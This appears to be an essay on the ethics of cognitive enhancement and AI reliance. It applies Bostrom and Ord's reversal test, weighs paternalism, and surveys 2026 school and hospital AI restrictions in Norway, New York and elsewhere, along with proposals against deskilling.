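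Critics of an enhancement can sometimes pass the reversal test. For example, they could object to making everyone four inches taller because clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, and there would be no obvious benefit to make up for it. Bostrom and Ord accept that Sandel may pass too, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they missed one way of meeting the burden of proof.

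The reversal test supports aids that strengthen a capacity better than it supports tools that replace one. Few people would want a worse memory, so those who object to a safe drug that improves memory need to explain why. But a tool that makes people worse at reasoning causes a loss that nearly everyone would reject. Bostrom and Ord say that it would be the height of foolishness to lower one's own intelligence, for instance by eating lead paint. Anyone who agrees has a reason to worry about a chatbot that does something similar, even if the effect is gradual.

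Defenders of AI can apply the test to reliance on tools instead. People who object to relying more on machines to think seldom want to give up calculators and search engines, so they seem to believe that reliance was at the right level just before chatbots arrived. Some critics can answer that they do want less of it. Norway, for example, took smartphones out of its schools two years before it restricted AI. Others can deny that reliance is a single quantity. A pupil who uses a calculator on a physics problem still has to work out what to calculate, whereas one who gives the whole problem to a chatbot doesn't. So a critic can accept the calculator and reject the chatbot without thinking any particular year was ideal.

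In a longer version of the test, Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage and that people use a permanent gene therapy to make up for it. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone is about to become cleverer than people were before the poisoning. It would be absurd to put more poison in the water to prevent this, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been worth having even without the poison.

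Whether to withdraw a tool once the shortage that prompted its use has ended depends on what the tool is for. Suppose a hospital loses half its radiologists and brings in AI to keep detecting cancers at the same rate. Once the hospital has hired replacements, it would be odd to switch off the AI if the new radiologists find more cancers with it. But if a school gives pupils a chatbot while their teacher is ill, parents may reasonably want the school to take it away when she returns, because they sent their children there to learn and not to produce answers.

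### When it is better to wait

A critic can also pass the reversal test by pointing to the burden of making the change. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, which has kept feet and pounds although few people doubt that the metric system is better. They reply that the burden of moving to higher intelligence would come once, while the benefits would be permanent. With tools that replace a skill, going back may be harder than the original change, because people would have to relearn what they had forgotten.

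Suppose an aid has a 30% chance of being harmful. Over ten years, people will gain 4 points a year from it if it is harmless and lose 6 points a year if it is harmful. If nobody can undo the decision, adopting it now is worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60, or 10 points on average. If a year's study would settle the question, people could wait, adopt the aid only if it is harmless, and gain 4 points a year for the remaining nine years. That is worth 0.7 × 36, or 25.2 points on average. It's therefore better to wait, even though adopting the aid now is better than never adopting it.

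The result changes if people can drop a harmful aid after a year and get their skills back. Adopting the aid now is then worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 6, or 26.2 points, which is slightly more than waiting. Bostrom and Ord are right that uncertainty alone is no reason to hold off, since an aid may also turn out better than expected. Irreversibility can justify a pause, but only if somebody uses the pause to find out what the aid does.

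### Who may decide

A restriction can do more good than harm without anyone having the right to impose it. Harm to others is the least disputed ground for restricting what adults do. For example, a hospital may require a surgeon to keep up her unaided skills because her patients will suffer if she can't cope without the software.

People can also harm one another by competing, as the two scholarship applicants did by both using AI. In Pomona College's *Sandel against enhancement*, a page of notes for a 2007 course, Eleanor Brown and Michael Green discuss a ban on growth hormone for children of average height. Parents who buy the hormone to make their children taller than other people's mostly cancel out one another's efforts. The ban need not be paternalistic, since the parents might well want it themselves. But Brown and Green point out that this reasoning doesn't apply to enhancements people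 want for their own sake, such as a memory that lets someone enjoy a long novel more.

Restrictions for a person's own good are easiest to justify for children. A nine-year-old can't judge which abilities she will want at thirty, and adults already make her go to school. But a ban on AI could also hurt her later, if she needs to know how to use it well.

Stopping a competent adult from letting his own skills fade is much harder to justify. Some philosophers accept paternalism only when people don't understand what they are choosing. That condition may often hold here, since adults may be no more aware of the effect on their skills than the Turkish pupils were. But ignorance is mainly a reason to inform people. An app could offer its users a short unaided test every month and show them how their scores change. If someone sees that he is getting worse at mental arithmetic and doesn't care,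 he has made an informed choice, and ignorance is no longer a reason to stop him.

The problem is deeper if a restriction rests on the claim that reasoning is good in itself. Many liberals, following John Rawls, think that a government should justify its basic laws with reasons that citizens with different ideals can accept. A retired man who would rather fish than think hard can object that the state should not enforce a philosopher's view of the good life. Joseph Raz and other perfectionist liberals reply that governments may help people to live well, preferably without coercion, and already do so when they pay for museums and libraries. Ferdman's proposals for community centres and better public spaces are help of this kind, and they need much less justification than a ban because anyone who isn't interested can stay away.

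Governments also have reasons for restriction that don't depend on perfectionism. Jurors have to weigh evidence and voters have to judge arguments, so everyone has an interest in other people's ability to reason. This supports teaching every child to reason without help, but probably not requiring adults to keep practising. Schools can't be fully neutral, because every timetable favours some abilities over others, and putting a chatbot in every classroom also reflects a view about what children should become.

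### Proposals from bans to promotion

Some critics want bans. In 2002 George Annas and two colleagues argued for an international treaty against cloning and inheritable genetic changes. The case for this ban is stronger than for bans on most other aids because the people affected can't undo the change. For AI, the best-known proposals concern schools. In the petition *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, Haimson asked New York's mayor and schools chancellor to halt both new contracts and AI products that pupils were already using.

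Santoni de Sio and colleagues would instead set rules for each activity according to its purpose. Enck (2013), in *Enhancing the Virtues of Students*, would let students use enhancement drugs if their reasons reflect good character, under a rule that works like an honour code. A student who takes a drug because she loves learning would qualify, but one who takes it to finish the minimum number of assignments and skip the lectures would not. A college couldn't enforce this rule, since anyone can claim a good motive, though it might influence how students think about the drugs. The rule is also unsuited to tools that do the work for students, because a student who loves learning but copies a chatbot's answers gets no more practice than a lazy one.

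A different approach is to allow the aid but require people to practise without it, as the US Naval Academy does with navigation by the stars. Similarly, in 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. For medical training, Tsim and colleagues propose marking some tasks as "Non-Negotiable", so that a trainee learns them from human experts without AI. These tasks require ethical, personal or hands-on judgment, or are ones the trainee must learn. The list would differ from one trainee to another. Tsim and colleagues want trainees to become good at sorting tasks themselves, but they cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which more than nine in ten overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients. Supervisors should therefore probably do the sorting at first. Nobody has yet tested the scheme.

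Other proposals put the duty on the companies that make AI. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, call deskilling and addiction overlooked risks of AI. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Among about 18,000 papers from 2025, they found ten on threats to people's thinking or mental health and none on deskilling. This shows neglect among technical researchers, although researchers in medicine, education and economics have studied deskilling a good deal. Chalkidis and Søgaard think companies have little incentive to act, because an assistant that makes people think may seem less helpful and one that tells them to stop using it loses business. They therefore call for regulation and public information campaigns as well as better design.

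Their main design proposal is an assistant that asks users to reflect or to do part of the task. In a demonstration, they told a chatbot to protect the user's skills. When asked for a recipe, it replied with questions instead of a long answer. This shows that such a chatbot is easy to make, but it doesn't show whether people learn more from it or would choose to use it. The Turkish trial gives better evidence that a chatbot like this needn't harm learning.

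Chalkidis and Søgaard also want enforced time limits, especially for vulnerable users such as adolescents who use AI heavily. Time limits may help with addiction, but they are poorly suited to preventing deskilling, because a pupil can learn a lot from an hour of arguing with a chatbot and nothing from copying an answer in ten seconds. They say that only China has passed rules that address these risks directly, and those rules, which include time limits and reminders, seem to be mainly about mental health. They also admit that most of the studies they rely on are self-report surveys, so it is hard to tell whether AI caused the problems. Such evidence is too weak to justify shutting adults out of a service they want to use.

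At the permissive end, carlolc would let students learn from honest marks which skills they still need. Bostrom and Ord go further and favour developing and using cognitive enhancements. They suggest that public health care could offer these affordably so that not only the rich benefit. Savulescu holds that parents are morally obliged to select the children with the best prospects, but he does not call for forcing them to. These arguments concern aids that strengthen people's abilities. Promoting a tool that replaces abilities requires a further argument that its users will keep the skills they need.

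### Rules for schools and hospitals

In 2026, school authorities began to restrict AI on a large scale. Reuters' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026) quotes Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who worries that young children who use AI will skip important steps in their education. CADE's *Norway to restrict generative AI use in schools for younger pupils* reports that pupils in the first seven grades, usually aged 6 to 13, should generally not use it in school, while older pupils may use it under stricter guidance. The government also faced a broad fall in test scores, but AI is unlikely to be the main cause, because the fall was already serious enough in 2024 for the government to ban smartphones.

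New York City announced a one-year moratorium on AI for pupils up to about the age of fourteen. It covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's public-school pupils, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own". The moratorium has exceptions for pupils with disabilities and those learning English. Up to 50,000 high-school students may use one of five approved tools, mostly for short periods. One coaches them through mathematics step by step for 20 minutes a week and prompts them to explain their reasoning. *My Six-Year-Old Told Me to Say No to AI* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Los Angeles went further and switched off generative AI for every student. Illingworth opposes such bans and says education has tried prohibition before. Julie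 Samuels, who heads the technology group Tech:NYC, praised New York's process but wants high-school students to have more access.

The best evidence for these rules is again the Turkish trial, but its participants were high school students, so it applies better to New York's high schools than to the city's younger classes. It supports letting older students use tools that give hints but leave the thinking to them. The city has to extrapolate from this for younger children. It's reasonable to think that those still learning to read and count have more to lose, but the trial didn't test this.

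A pause is more useful if it produces evidence, and New York's may not produce much. In *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, New York City Public Schools promises only a "limited evaluation plan" for the high-school pilots, and the city's advisers are due to make recommendations in April 2027, before the school year ends. Researchers will have no group of younger pupils using AI to compare with the rest. The city also introduced limits on screen time when it began the pause, so if test scores rise, nobody will know which rule was responsible. The city could learn more by randomly choosing some schools to try an AI tutor that gives hints.

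Bans at school also don't stop a twelve-year-old from using a chatbot for homework. A proposal in Norway addresses this better by having the government hold more exams with limited access to aids, including oral exams, according to the country's parliament (Stortinget, 2026). Pupils who expect an exam without AI have a reason to practise without it at home, and nobody has to police how they study. The exams would also give researchers a regular measure of unaided skill. But an exam at the end of a course reveals problems too late to fix, so teachers would also need to give short unaided tests during the course.

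Medical bodies have issued more principles than restrictions. In 2025 the Association of American Medical Colleges published seven principles and a policy checklist for AI in medical education. Tsim and colleagues object that such policies apply to whole groups of students, while each trainee decides many times a day whether to open an AI tool. They cite a survey in which 97% of trainee doctors had received no formal teaching about AI and 86% were already using it. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reports that the American Medical Association issued a framework in August 2026 in which it insists on a central role for doctors in patient care. But doctors can stay in charge and still lose their skills, as Bainbridge's plant operators did.

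*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment. The mixed results of the colonoscopy studies give hospitals reason to check how well doctors work without AI, but not yet a good reason to withhold AI from patients who would benefit.
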